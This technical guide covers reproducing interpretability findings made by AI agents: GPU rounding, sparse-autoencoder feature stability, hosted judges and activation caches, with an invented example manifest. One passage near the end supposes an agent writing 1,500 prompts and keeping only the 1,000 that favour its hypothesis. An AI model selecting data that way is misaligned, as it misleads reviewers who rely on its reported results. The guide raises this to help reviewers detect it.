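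No batch size reliably keeps variation low. Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches, while *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found more with large ones. A reviewer is better off copying the original batch size than trying to pick a good one.

### Making the numbers repeat

*Vosti* (2026) defines a system as deterministic if the same model, configuration, prompt and sampling state always give logits that match to the last bit. The definition covers more than batching, because a server can also change the logits by splitting a long prompt into pieces or reusing stored results from an earlier request. Similarly, activations saved while a model writes a text may differ slightly from those computed later by running the finished text through the model in one pass.

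For an agent that runs an open-weight model on its own GPU, the easiest way to make a run reproducible is to record the setup. Cankaya got bit-identical activations and outputs by fixing the GPU type, the software versions, the attention code, the quantization, the way the model was split across GPUs and the batch size. This needed no special settings and did not slow the runs. Two A100s from different cloud providers gave identical results. A major update of NVIDIA's software changed the activations by 1% to 5%, so there is good reason to ship the container as well as the package list.

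On a shared server, the operator can't fix the batch size so easily. Batch-invariant kernels solve this but are slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 with the first version of the new kernels and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *IsoMoE* (2026) cites drops of up to 52% in tokens served per second. The slowdown is shrinking, and according to Cankaya, DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the kernels it built for its V4 models.

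Qi and colleagues keep the standard kernels and fix the shape of the batch instead. Their system pads every prompt to a set width and always uses the same number of rows, so changing the other prompts in a batch doesn't affect a prompt's result. This takes 0.5% to 0.8% longer than ordinary batching in PyTorch, the software library most of these experiments use. The guarantee holds only for one batch size on one setup, which is enough for a batch of 1,000 stored prompts.

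None of these methods makes two types of GPU give identical results. Yuan and colleagues come close by storing weights in bfloat16 and doing the arithmetic in 32 bits. Rounding differences remain but rarely change a token. Plain 32-bit models use twice the memory and time of bfloat16 ones, and the mixed method saves about a third of that memory.

Cooper and colleagues go further with kernels that add in the same order on every GPU. On an A100, an L40S and an H100, these kernels gave bit-identical results for a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Their system ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than Yuan and colleagues' method. The kernels can't use the GPU's fastest circuits, and in a typical step of generating text they were 2.4 times slower than kernels that do. The attention code can still differ between GPUs, but across the twelve combinations of model and test set, the only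 remaining mismatch was one problem in which two tokens were exactly tied on the H100.

A reviewer without the original GPU can also imitate its rounding on an ordinary processor. Badash and colleagues wrote a program that does this for three generations of NVIDIA GPU, and it matched the real hardware in all 100,000 random tests. The program took 41 to 53 seconds to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. At that speed, one pass of the 1,000 invented prompts would take roughly 25 minutes through GPT-2 small and about a day through a model with 8 billion weights, and each patched run would add more time. Badash and colleagues reproduced only single multiplications, but Cankaya built a similar program and reproduced a full pass through a 36-layer model with 4 billion weights.

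### When rounding can change a finding

Bit-identical results make a rerun easy to judge, but most findings don't need them. Cooper and colleagues measured how far the gap between a model's top two logits moves from one GPU to another. In bfloat16 the median shift was 0.063. If the logit difference on each invented prompt moved by about that much in a random direction, the average over 1,000 prompts would move by only

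0.063 ÷ √1000 ≈ 0.002.

With an average logit difference of 3.56, rounding changes the 87% figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even if every prompt shifted in the same direction, the average logit difference would move by less than 2%. Chance variation in the prompts and procedure, which is 3 points in the invented example, is far larger. So if a reviewer gets 81% instead of 87%, rounding is almost certainly not the reason.

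The choice of measure affects how much noise appears in the result. Fu and colleagues found that rounding moves logits by similar amounts everywhere but moves probabilities much more in the middle of their range. If two tokens compete, a shift of 0.063 in the gap between their logits changes a probability of 50% by about 1.6 points and a probability of 99% by only 0.06 points. A finding based on one prompt where the model is undecided is therefore much less stable than an average logit difference.

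A small rounding difference can change a result completely when there is a cutoff. Many dictionaries set a feature to zero unless it passes a threshold. Suppose the bfloat16 sum above, which came to 1.0078 in one order and 1 in the other, feeds a feature with a threshold of 1.005. The feature is active in the first case and off in the second. Other dictionaries keep only the largest few features on each token, so rounding can change which of two nearly tied features is kept. It can also change which feature the agent selects. If feature 4127 matched the repeated name only slightly better than the runner-up, a rerun on another GPU could report a different index. Publishing the runner-up's score alongside the winner's lets a reviewer see how close the choice was.

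Long generated texts are the hardest to reproduce, since one changed token changes everything after it. Qi and colleagues traced one divergence to token 280, where a logit had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest change possible in bfloat16 at that size.

Cooper and colleagues' data show how quickly the risk grows. For small values, the chance that the top two tokens lie within x of each other is roughly 0.1x. A shift changes the winner only if it is larger than the gap and goes in the right direction, which happens half the time. With a typical shift of 0.063, the chance of a change at any one token is

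p ≈ ½ × 0.1 × 0.063 ≈ 0.003,

and the chance of at least one change in L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. That is about 47% for 200 tokens and 96% for 1,000. In 32-bit arithmetic the typical shift is around 0.00002, and the chance over 1,000 tokens falls to about 0.1%. Cooper and colleagues used a fuller version of this calculation to predict how often texts would differ, and their predictions were typically about one and a half times the measured rate.

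An experiment that generates text and then studies it should therefore save the generated tokens and pass them through the model again. For the remaining numbers, a reviewer needs a tolerance that allows for rounding.

### Hosted models in the pipeline

The subject model is often the only open-weight model in the experiment. A company usually hosts the model that runs the agent, and may also host the labeller, which writes a description for each feature, and the judge, which scores outputs. The company can update these models without renaming them, or retire them, and it controls the hardware they run on. Wimbauer and colleagues asked one open-weight model, at temperature zero, whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38%, 50% or 56%, depending on the serving software and the GPU. A judge's yes-or-no verdicts could change for the same reasons, even if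 its weights stayed the same.

An agent cannot archive a hosted model, so for every call it should save the full request, the full reply, the date, the settings and the most specific version name the provider offers. During a rerun, the program can use the saved replies instead of calling the provider, and a reviewer can then recompute every later step. If the hosted model served as a judge, the rerun will repeat any wrong verdicts it gave, so matching results don't show that the verdicts were correct.

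How much losing a model matters depends on what it was used for. Losing the agent's model does little harm, because a same-code rerun needs only the code the agent wrote and a fresh-agent rerun should use a different model. Losing the labeller matters a little more, but a reviewer can still test its saved labels on new text.

The judge matters most because it produces the numbers. If a finding depends on a judge's scores, the package should include the scoring instructions, the verdict on every item and a hand-scored sample. A reviewer can then measure how well a replacement judge agrees with the original verdicts and the human scores before using it. An open-weight judge is better still, because the manifest can identify it by revision and hash, just as it does the subject model.

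The invented agent's manifest now gets these lines:

```
# INVENTED EXAMPLE, continued
subject_model: GPT-2 small, revision 3fa81c6...
weights_file: model.safetensors, sha256:5d0e..., checked at every run
if_loading_fails: stop
tokenizer: same revision, start marker added
token_ids: tokens.npy, sha256:a91b...
model_library: TransformerLens, weight adjustments off
precision: 32-bit storage and arithmetic, fast 10-digit mode off
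quantization: none
hardware: 1 A100
batches: 50 prompts, file order, padded to 24 tokens
seeds: prompts 11, three-name sentences 12
three_name_file: reference.jsonl, sha256:e07d...
repeat_check: run 17 repeated on same machine, identical hash
agent_model: hosted, dated version, all replies in trace.jsonl
labeller_model: hosted, dated version, replies in labels.jsonl
judge_model: none
```

A reviewer could now run the patching code on the same model with the same inputs. To check feature 4127, they would also need the dictionary it belongs to, but so far the manifest records only that dictionary's size and layer.

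## Naming the dictionary: why a feature number is not enough

In the invented finding, 4127 is a row number in one file of weights, and rebuilding the dictionary would almost certainly put a different feature in that row.

### What a feature number points to

The weighted sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … that approximates an activation x is the second half of a sparse autoencoder, the decoder, which also adds a constant vector c. The first half, the encoder, computes each feature's weight:

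fᵢ = σ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Each feature has two directions. The encoder direction wᵢ determines which tokens activate the feature, and the decoder direction dᵢ is what the feature adds to the rebuilt activation. The numbers bᵢ and the vector c are learned constants. Some dictionaries also subtract c from x before the encoder step, which changes every weight. The function σ sets most weights to zero, and different dictionaries use different versions of it.

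A ReLU dictionary zeroes negative values, and a JumpReLU dictionary zeroes everything below a threshold that it learns separately for each feature. In both cases, a reviewer could compute feature 4127 from its own encoder direction, constants and threshold. A TopK dictionary keeps only the k largest values on each token, so feature 4127 may be off because k other features scored higher, and the reviewer needs the whole encoder to check. A BatchTopK dictionary keeps the largest values across a batch, so unless the publisher provides a fixed cutoff, a feature can switch on or off depending on the other prompts in the batch.

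Many researchers also shift and scale the activations before training. Suppose a dictionary expects activations divided by 10, a feature's constant is −2.5, and the raw activation gives w · x = 20. The correct value is 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the feature is off. A reviewer who forgets to divide gets 17.5 and concludes that the feature is strongly active. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) includes the scaling in its equations. If the dictionary divides activations by α, the feature adds α fᵢdᵢ to the original activation, and a reviewer who leaves out α when ablating the feature will remove the wrong amount. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues avoid the problem in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) by folding the shift and scale into the weights after training.

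SAELens, a popular library for training and loading dictionaries, won't catch a wrong layer, because it accepts any activation with the right number of dimensions and every layer of GPT-2 small has 768. Even "layer 7" is ambiguous, because the output of block 7 is also the input of block 8, which some researchers would call layer 8.

### Matching features between dictionaries

The order of the rows means nothing. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that if someone shuffles the encoder and decoder in the same way, the dictionary does exactly what it did before, with every feature under a new number. To find out whether a feature reappears in another dictionary, researchers therefore compare directions. Gerasimov and colleagues use this procedure:

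1. Train N more dictionaries on the same data with the same settings, changing only the seed.
2. In each one, compute the cosine similarity between the cited feature's decoder direction and every decoder direction. The cosine is 1 for two directions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.
3. Count a match if the highest cosine is at least 0.7.
4. Divide the number of matches by N to estimate the feature's reappearance probability.

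Here is the procedure worked by hand for a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and four retrained dictionaries of two features each. The cosine of two directions of length 1 is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates.

| New dictionary | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Cosines | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.60, 0.96 | feature 2 |
| B | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.80, 0.28 | feature 1 |
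| C | (1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.60, 0.00 | none |
| D | (−1, 0) | (0.28, 0.96) | −0.60, 0.94 | feature 2 |

The feature reappears in three of four dictionaries, so its estimated reappearance rate is 0.75. This figure is rough, because a feature that reappears half the time would still appear in at least three of four dictionaries 31% of the time. A high cosine is easy to get by chance in two dimensions, but in 768 dimensions the best of 16,384 random directions would typically reach only about 0.15, so a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance.

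This procedure lets two features share the same partner. Paulo and Belrose use the Hungarian algorithm, which gives every feature a different partner to maximize total similarity. They count a feature as shared only if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction give it the same partner, each with a cosine of at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues tried one-to-one pairing on their own dictionaries and got nearly the same set of matches.

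### How much survives a new seed

Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, trained from different seeds, shared only 30% of their features. For dictionaries of 32,768 features on the much smaller Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. When they compared nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

Features match much more often in small dictionaries. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports an average match rate of 93.3% across five seeds for dictionaries with only 15 features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match was 91.8% for a dictionary of 512 features, 87.0% for one of 4,096 and 54.5% for one of 32,768. The largest dictionary also allowed twice as many active features per token, which Paulo and Belrose found lowers the overlap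 too.

The closest evidence for the invented finding comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who trained 96 TopK dictionaries with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the same layer and dictionary size as in that finding. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing at least 95% of the time, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing at most 5% of the time. Longer training reduced the unstable share at first, but it levelled off at around 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

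Stable features were also active more often, on 0.44% of tokens on average compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. To allow for this, the researchers switched off four unstable features for every stable one, but losing the stable features still harmed the dictionary's reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions much more. Unstable features tended to respond to fragments of text, such as words starting with "Tro". Stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. A feature that tracks a repeated name sounds more like a stable one, but its publisher should measure whether it is.

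### When only the subspace recurs

A feature can fail to reappear even though the new dictionary covers the same part of the activation space. Suppose three features in one dictionary point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another run might learn (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which span the same three-dimensional space. The highest cosine between a feature in one set and a feature in the other is 2/3, so no features match at a threshold of 0.7.

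Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also described the unstable features of other dictionaries well. They also built artificial data with 80 independent features and 20 that lay in one plane. Dictionaries recovered the independent features almost every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

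This suggests how to salvage a finding when its feature doesn't recur. The researcher can collect the features related to the repeated name from several dictionaries, find the subspace they share, and claim that this subspace carries the information. The package should then include the vectors that define the subspace and evidence that a random subspace of the same size does worse, because a large enough subspace will contain almost anything. The unstable features in GPT-2 effectively fill around 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, so their recurrence as a group is weak evidence about any one of them.

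### Training more stable dictionaries

Some kinds of dictionary are more stable than others, but the more stable ones usually reproduce the activations less accurately. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this accuracy with explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that a dictionary reproduces. A ReLU dictionary with about 91 active features per token had only 0.6% unstable features but explained only 85.6% of the variance. A TopK dictionary with 80 active features explained 90.2%, with 11.8% unstable. A JumpReLU dictionary with 93 active features also explained 90.2%, with only 3.8% unstable, so it looks like the best compromise of the three.

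Researchers disagree about TopK, though. Paulo and Belrose also found it less stable than ReLU, but *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) found it more consistent, with a similarity score of 0.80 between runs. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) notes that studies differ in which random choices they vary and which features they count. Differences in the number of dead features, which never activate, may explain part of the conflict.

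Several changes to training also help:

- *Aligned encoders and decoders.* Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, force wᵢ · dᵢ to equal 1 for every feature. On Gemma 2 2B this made dictionaries from different seeds more alike throughout training, and it nearly eliminated dead features.
- *A penalty on large weights.* Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, raised the strictly shared portion of live features from under 2% to about 35%. But in one dictionary the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive, and they suspect that much of the gain comes from having a smaller dictionary.
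- *Pooling.* Gerasimov and colleagues collected the directions from many runs, dropped near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The catch is that somebody has to train all the source dictionaries.

Archetypal autoencoders are the most disputed method. Fel and colleagues proposed them in 2025 and reported much more stable features. The autoencoders restrict each decoder direction to a mixture of reference points, which come from clustering the activations. Brzozowski and Chung found that every run started from the same reference points, so the decoders were identical before training began.

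With the same starting points, two runs of an ordinary TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M ended up closer together (average cosine distance of 0.112) than two archetypal runs (0.170). With random starting points, archetypal dictionaries converged, but to a distance of about 0.35, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary ones.

Brzozowski and Chung also found that the published code skipped a step described in the paper, standardizing the activations. Activations often share a large common offset, and without this step all the reference points point in similar directions and look more alike than they are. The average cosine between reference points was 0.362 with the offset and 0.002 without it.

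Brzozowski and Chung used one layer of one small language model, images from a single category and one set of training settings, so archetypal dictionaries may do better elsewhere. Still, runs that share a starting point can't show that a feature would emerge from a different one. Anyone reporting a reappearance rate should say whether the runs differed in their starting weights, their data order or both. Public dictionaries can share a starting point too. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that it used the same seed for every dictionary in Gemma Scope, its public collection.

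### Matching effects as well as directions

Two features can point the same way but activate on different tokens. Li tested whether this matters in vision encoders, networks that turn an image into vectors. Li removed a feature, separately removed its match from a dictionary trained with another seed, and compared how the encoder's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the first feature. In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. In the worst setting, even when both the encoder and decoder cosines were above 0.7, 208 of 512 pairs failed.

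There is a cheaper check that doesn't require running the later layers. Li compares what the two features add to the activations and computes an error:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the features' decoder directions, ρ measures how closely their weights agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. An error of at most 0.25 counts as a pass. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.95 and r = 1, the error is about 0.20. If the features often activate on different tokens, so that ρ is only 0.6, the error rises to 0.86.

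The formula also shows that the usual matching threshold is loose. For any c and ρ, the smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)². At c = 0.7 that is at least 0.51, so a pair at the threshold can't pass, however well the weights agree. Li found that this check predicted the result of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs in each setting. It can't completely replace the full test, because one pair kept passing the check and failing the full test on new images.

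A causal result might also replicate when individual features don't. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, R A and Honnavar, 2026) studied small networks trained to solve physics equations. Only 1% to 2% of features had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7 in a dictionary trained with another seed. But removing the feature that best tracked a physical quantity tended to change the solution in a limited region, a result they describe as stable.

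Their evidence for this is weak. They measured stability across retrained physics networks, not across retrained dictionaries. They also report a spread below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their results table gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33 for all six.

In the invented example, a reviewer could still test the idea by rebuilding the dictionary several times and removing the feature that best tracks the repeated name from each rebuild. If the logit difference changes by a similar amount each time, the conclusion holds even if the features have different numbers and directions.

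### Moving a finding to a new dictionary

When a publisher releases a new version of a dictionary, people will want to know which feature has replaced 4127. The old number is no guide, but the same tests can give an answer:

1. Check that both dictionaries read the same point in the same model, and undo any difference in scaling.
2. Find the feature in the new dictionary whose decoder direction is closest to the old one.
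3. Run both features on the original prompts and compute Li's error.
4. Remove each feature in turn and compare the changes in the model's output.

If the new feature passes, the publisher can list its number next to the old one, along with the scores. If it fails, the finding should stay attached to the old dictionary, so that dictionary has to remain available. The old feature could also have split into several new ones. Li tried combinations of features from the second dictionary as replacements, but they passed only slightly more often than single matches.

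### How public registries name dictionaries

Neuronpedia's *Introduction* describes the site as a public database of data from inside models. According to *SAE Features*, an identifier consists of the model, the dictionary and the feature number, as in `gpt2-small@1-res-jb:1536`. The site's page for that feature also gives a repository path, the point in the model that the dictionary reads, the number format, the architecture and the training dataset. It doesn't give a revision or a hash, so the manifest has to record both, as it does for the subject model.

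The details on these pages also need checking. Neuronpedia's page for a Llama 3.1 8B dictionary lists the architecture as "jumprelu" but the activation function as "relu". A reviewer who relied on the second entry could leave out the thresholds. According to their pages, the GPT-2 dictionary reads the input of a block and the Llama dictionary reads the output, so the same layer number refers to a different point in each.

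SAELens identifies a dictionary by a release name and an ID, such as `gpt2-small-res-jb` and `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`. A list inside the library links these names to files, so finding the right file also depends on the library version, which the package list records. When SAELens loads a dictionary, it also returns the dictionary's original settings, which the agent can save with the results.

### Labels need their own record

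A label such as "repeated name" can change while the feature stays the same. Feature 1536 in the GPT-2 dictionary above has two labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as a concept, "explanations or reasons given for events or situations", while GPT-4o mini described it as a word, the term "explanation" in various contexts.

Neuronpedia's *fall update* announced new labels for many Gemma Scope features, written with a new prompt. An old label quoted in a paper might no longer match the page the paper links to.

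The prompt therefore needs a fixed version. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general*, the page for one labelling method, links to a line of code in a specific commit and states how much text the labeller sees. Its *oai_token-act-pair*, the page for an older method, mentions only the default prompts from the main branch, which can change at any time.

The labeller's saved replies also make mistakes visible. Some recent labels on Neuronpedia are broken. One is the single letter "M", and another is hundreds of words of the labelling model's own reasoning.

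Even a good label doesn't show that a feature will reappear. Paulo and Belrose had a language model test labels by using them to predict where features were active. One feature, labelled as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, scored 0.865 out of 1, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, and some of the labels still scored well. Almost none of those features were stable across seeds, so the reappearance rate revealed a problem that the label scores did not.

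### What to ship

The package should contain the dictionary's weights and the recipe for training it. SAELens' *training saes* gives a typical list of settings: the model, the point where the dictionary reads activations, the dataset, the number of features, the scaling method, the sparsity penalty and the learning schedule. The recipe should also include the seeds and the dataset's revision. A reviewer can use the weights to check feature 4127 itself, and can use the recipe to try to retrain the dictionary if they have enough compute.

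*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting how stable features are across seeds as well as how well the dictionary reconstructs activations. If a finding cites one feature, that feature's own reappearance rate matters most, because an average of 75% could include a feature that never reappears.

The invented manifest gains these lines:

```
# INVENTED EXAMPLE, continued
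dictionary_file: sae_layer7.safetensors, sha256:83fe...
dictionary_source: public repository, revision 90bd2e1...
dictionary_reads: output of block 7 (blocks.7.hook_resid_post)
dictionary_type: TopK, 64 active features per token
dictionary_scaling: folded into the weights
dictionary_recipe: sae_config.json, sha256:1c7a...
rebuilds: 4, new starting weights, same data order
feature_4127_cosines: 0.97, 0.93, 0.90, 0.41 (3 of 4 match)
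feature_4127_matches: 902, 15071, 11340, none
feature_4127_errors: 0.11, 0.19, 0.31, none (pass at 0.25)
rebuilds_with_a_repeated_name_feature: 4 of 4
label_4127: "second mention of a name"
label_prompt: label_prompt.txt, sha256:f40b...
label_examples: label_examples.jsonl, sha256:6d92...
```

These lines support a more careful version of the second claim. All four rebuilds had a feature that tracked the repeated name, but one of those features pointed in a different direction from feature 4127, and only two of the other three added nearly the same thing to the activations as 4127 did.

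## Storing activations: what to keep, what it costs and what it proves

To check whether feature 4127 tracks the repeated name, a reviewer needs GPT-2 small's layer-7 activations on the 1,000 invented prompts. The reviewer can run the model or load an activation cache, which is a file of activations that the agent saved during the original run. Loading a cache can save a lot of compute. But caches can get very large, a reviewer can't assume that the saved activations are right, and anyone who has the model can often work out the text that produced them.

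### What a reviewer can do with a cache

With the layer-7 activations and the dictionary's weights, a reviewer can recompute every feature's value on every cached token. They can then compare feature 4127 with the other 16,383 using a different statistic, or leave out prompts that look doubtful. They can fit a new probe for "this name has appeared before" and test it on held-out prompts. They can also run the rebuilt dictionaries on the same activations and repeat Li's less compute-intensive comparison of matched features.

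Patching still needs the model, because even a change at layer 7 means running the last four layers of GPT-2 small again. If the agent saved the two names' logits from the normal and patched runs, the reviewer can recompute the 87%, but they can't patch another head or try the other patching procedure without the model.

Re-encoding doesn't require full precision. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) rounded a GPT-2 small cache from 32 bits to 16 and ran an existing dictionary on both versions. On average, a feature's values in the two versions had a correlation of 0.99997. But shifting the cache by one token lowered the correlation to between 0.15 and 0.38, so a cache needs an index that gives the prompt and position of each row.

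The index should also list the rows the agent dropped. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the public dictionaries for Google's Gemma models and for Llama exclude start, end and padding tokens. The developers of Qwen Scope, a similar collection, also removed unusually large activations but didn't state the cutoff, so researchers evaluating it had to try cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size.

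### How much space it takes

The size of a cache is a simple product:

bytes = tokens × width × layers × bytes per number

The invented prompts average 15 tokens, so there are 15,000 token positions. At 768 numbers per activation and 4 bytes per number, one layer takes

15,000 × 768 × 1 × 4 ≈ 46 MB,

and all 12 layers take about 550 MB. The agent padded every prompt to 24 tokens, so keeping the padding would raise the figure for one layer to 74 MB.

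Now take a billion tokens from a model with a width of 7,168, stored at 2 bytes per number:

1,000,000,000 × 7,168 × 1 × 2 ≈ 14 TB.

That width is realistic. The model card for *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, lists a hidden dimension of 7,168 and 93 layers. Saving activations from every layer for a billion tokens would take about 1.3 petabytes (PB), while the token IDs would fit in 4 GB.

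Google DeepMind has published the largest storage figures. *Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper on its dictionaries for Gemma 2, puts 8 billion tokens from one point in one layer of the 9-billion-weight model at about 100 TiB, or 110 TB. This matches the formula for a model width of 3,584 and 4 bytes per stored number. Google DeepMind (2024) puts the project's total at about 20 PiB, or 23 PB. For Gemma Scope 2, which covers the Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 PB, nearly five times as much.

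The developers made those caches to train dictionaries, and keeping them made sense because they were used repeatedly. *Gemma Scope* estimates that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. Teams without enough disk space can generate activations as they train. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes doing this for an 8-billion-weight model on a single GPU, where saving activations first would have needed about 2 TB of storage and a disk that reads 500 MB per second. However, training a second dictionary at the same point in the model then requires computing the same activations again.

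Compression also reduces storage. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) cut the cache for a 300-million-token run on a small Llama model from about 20 TB to around 4 TB by storing 8-bit numbers and compressing the files. But the paper also reports a compression ratio of up to 3.6, which would leave 5.6 TB. The 8-bit conversion introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%.

### Choosing what to keep

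For the invented finding, the options look like this. The first row assumes that the dictionary's training data contained a billion tokens.

| What the publisher keeps | Size | What a reviewer can do without running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the dictionary's training activations | about 3 TB | retrain the dictionary, and everything below |
| Layer 7 on the 1,000 prompts | 46 MB | re-encode, refit probes, recompute statistics |
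| Only the active features on those prompts | about 6 MB | recompute statistics about features |
| Summary statistics, such as two averages per feature | about 130 KB | check the reported numbers against each other |
| The recipe alone (code and token IDs) | under 1 MB | read the method |

The training activations take up the most space, and Yeung's results suggest they are rarely worth shipping. Retraining a GPT-2 dictionary on an identical cache with the same seed reproduced it exactly. But after Yeung rounded the cache to 16 bits, only 60.6% of the features had a close counterpart in the retrained dictionary. When Yeung instead changed about 15,000 of the cache's 15 billion numbers by the smallest possible step, 70.5% had one. A looser matching rule raised the 70.5% to 89.8%, so most of the features lost in that test had shifted rather than vanished.

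With a new seed, only 23.0% of features still had a match, well below the 75% that Gerasimov and colleagues found for GPT-2 small. Yeung used a different matching rule, which requires two features' values to correlate above 0.9 on the same tokens, and the training runs were short. Training ten times longer raised the share to 42.3%.

A reviewer who regenerates the training activations on another GPU will get slightly different numbers because of rounding, so they should expect a noticeably different dictionary when they retrain it. If the publisher shares the trained dictionary, the reviewer gets the exact features in a file of about 100 MB.

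If training activations must be kept, the compression method matters. Yeung found that a simple 4-bit format, with one scale for each token, kept only 15.6% of features, fewer than survive a change of seed. A few of the 768 channels hold much larger values than the rest, so covering them uses most of the 16 levels. Standardizing each channel first raised the share to 38.0% at the same file size.

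Saving fewer numbers per token is riskier than saving fewer tokens. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes an image-model cache that keeps only some token positions, lists which ones, and projects each activation down to 1,024 numbers. Dropping positions does no harm if the list is saved with the cache, but projecting does, because a dictionary needs every channel. When Yeung retrained a dictionary on randomly projected GPT-2 activations, only 2.8% of features survived.

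Saving only the active features is a reasonable middle option. The invented dictionary has 64 active features per token, and storing an index and a value for each takes 6 bytes, so a token takes 384 bytes instead of 3,072. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports about 12 GB per layer for 24 million tokens stored this way, and about five GPU-hours to compute them. With only the features saved, the reviewer has to trust that the agent ran the encoder correctly and can't try another dictionary.

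For most findings, it is best to store the activations behind the headline numbers, along with the recipe that lets a reviewer with the model regenerate everything else. If the reviewer's result disagrees, comparing the two sets of activations shows whether the runs had already diverged in the activations or only in the later analysis. Summary statistics don't allow this comparison, and they give the reviewer nothing to test against the model.

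### Checking the cache against the model

Evidence from a cache is circular unless someone checks the cache itself. If the agent saved the wrong layer, every statistic the reviewer recomputes will still agree with the write-up, because both come from the same file. *KVShareArena* (2026) raises a related problem for caches that servers reuse between requests. One party can alter a cache before another reads it, and the second party can't easily verify it.

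The reviewer can break the circle by running the model on a random sample of the rows and comparing the results with the file. Suppose a fraction f of the rows is wrong. One randomly chosen row is correct with probability 1 − f, and n independently chosen rows are all correct with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one wrong row is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the rows are wrong and the reviewer checks 300, the chance is

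1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the cache, so 300 rows work as well for a billion tokens as for 15,000. Even if each row needs 1,000 tokens of preceding text, the reviewer runs the model on 300,000 tokens, or 0.03% of the billion. For GPT-2 small, the reviewer could recompute the whole file.

The random sample is much less likely to catch rarer errors. If only 0.1% of rows are wrong, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding at least one, and the reviewer needs about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. A few wrong rows barely change an average over the whole file unless their values are extreme, but they can seriously affect a claim that rests on the few tokens where a feature is strongest. For such a claim, the reviewer should recompute all of those tokens' rows as well as the random sample.

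Errors also tend to come in groups. If the agent mishandled 10 of the 1,000 prompts, every row from those prompts is wrong. A reviewer who checks 300 rows by running 20 prompts and checking all 15 rows of each will catch the error only about 18% of the time. Checking one row from each of 300 prompts catches it about 97% of the time. The reviewer should also choose the rows after the publisher has released the cache's hash, so that nobody can correct only the rows the reviewer will check.

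A row recomputed on a different GPU will rarely match to the last bit, so the reviewer has to tell rounding from real errors. A wrong token is easy to recognise. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) rebuilt prompts from GPT-2's last-layer activations, ran them through the model, and added up the squared error along each prompt. The total stayed near 10⁻¹¹ for correct prompts and ended up about ten orders of magnitude higher for prompts with a wrong token. They used full precision, so the gap will be narrower for 16-bit activations. A quantized copy of the model is harder to spot than a wrong token, but reviewers can detect that too, even from compressed fingerprints of the activations.

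Random checks can't detect a biased choice of prompts. Suppose the agent wrote 1,500 sentences, kept the 1,000 on which feature 4127 behaved as hoped, and saved correct activations for those. Every row the reviewer recomputes will match. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) describes the same limit for companies that serve models. Matching activations show that the activations are consistent with the text, but a dishonest provider could have written the text by other means and computed the activations afterwards. To catch biased selection, the reviewer needs the trace, the script that generated the prompts, or new prompts of their own.

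The check can also miss the agent's mistake if the reviewer repeats it, for instance by reading the input of block 7 when the dictionary takes the block's output.

### Recovering the text from activations

Someone with the subject model can usually recover the input text from cached activations, even if the text itself isn't stored. In GPT-2, each row of activations depends only on the tokens up to that position, so the first row depends only on the first token. An attacker can try tokens until one reproduces that row, then keep that token in place and search for the second token in the same way.

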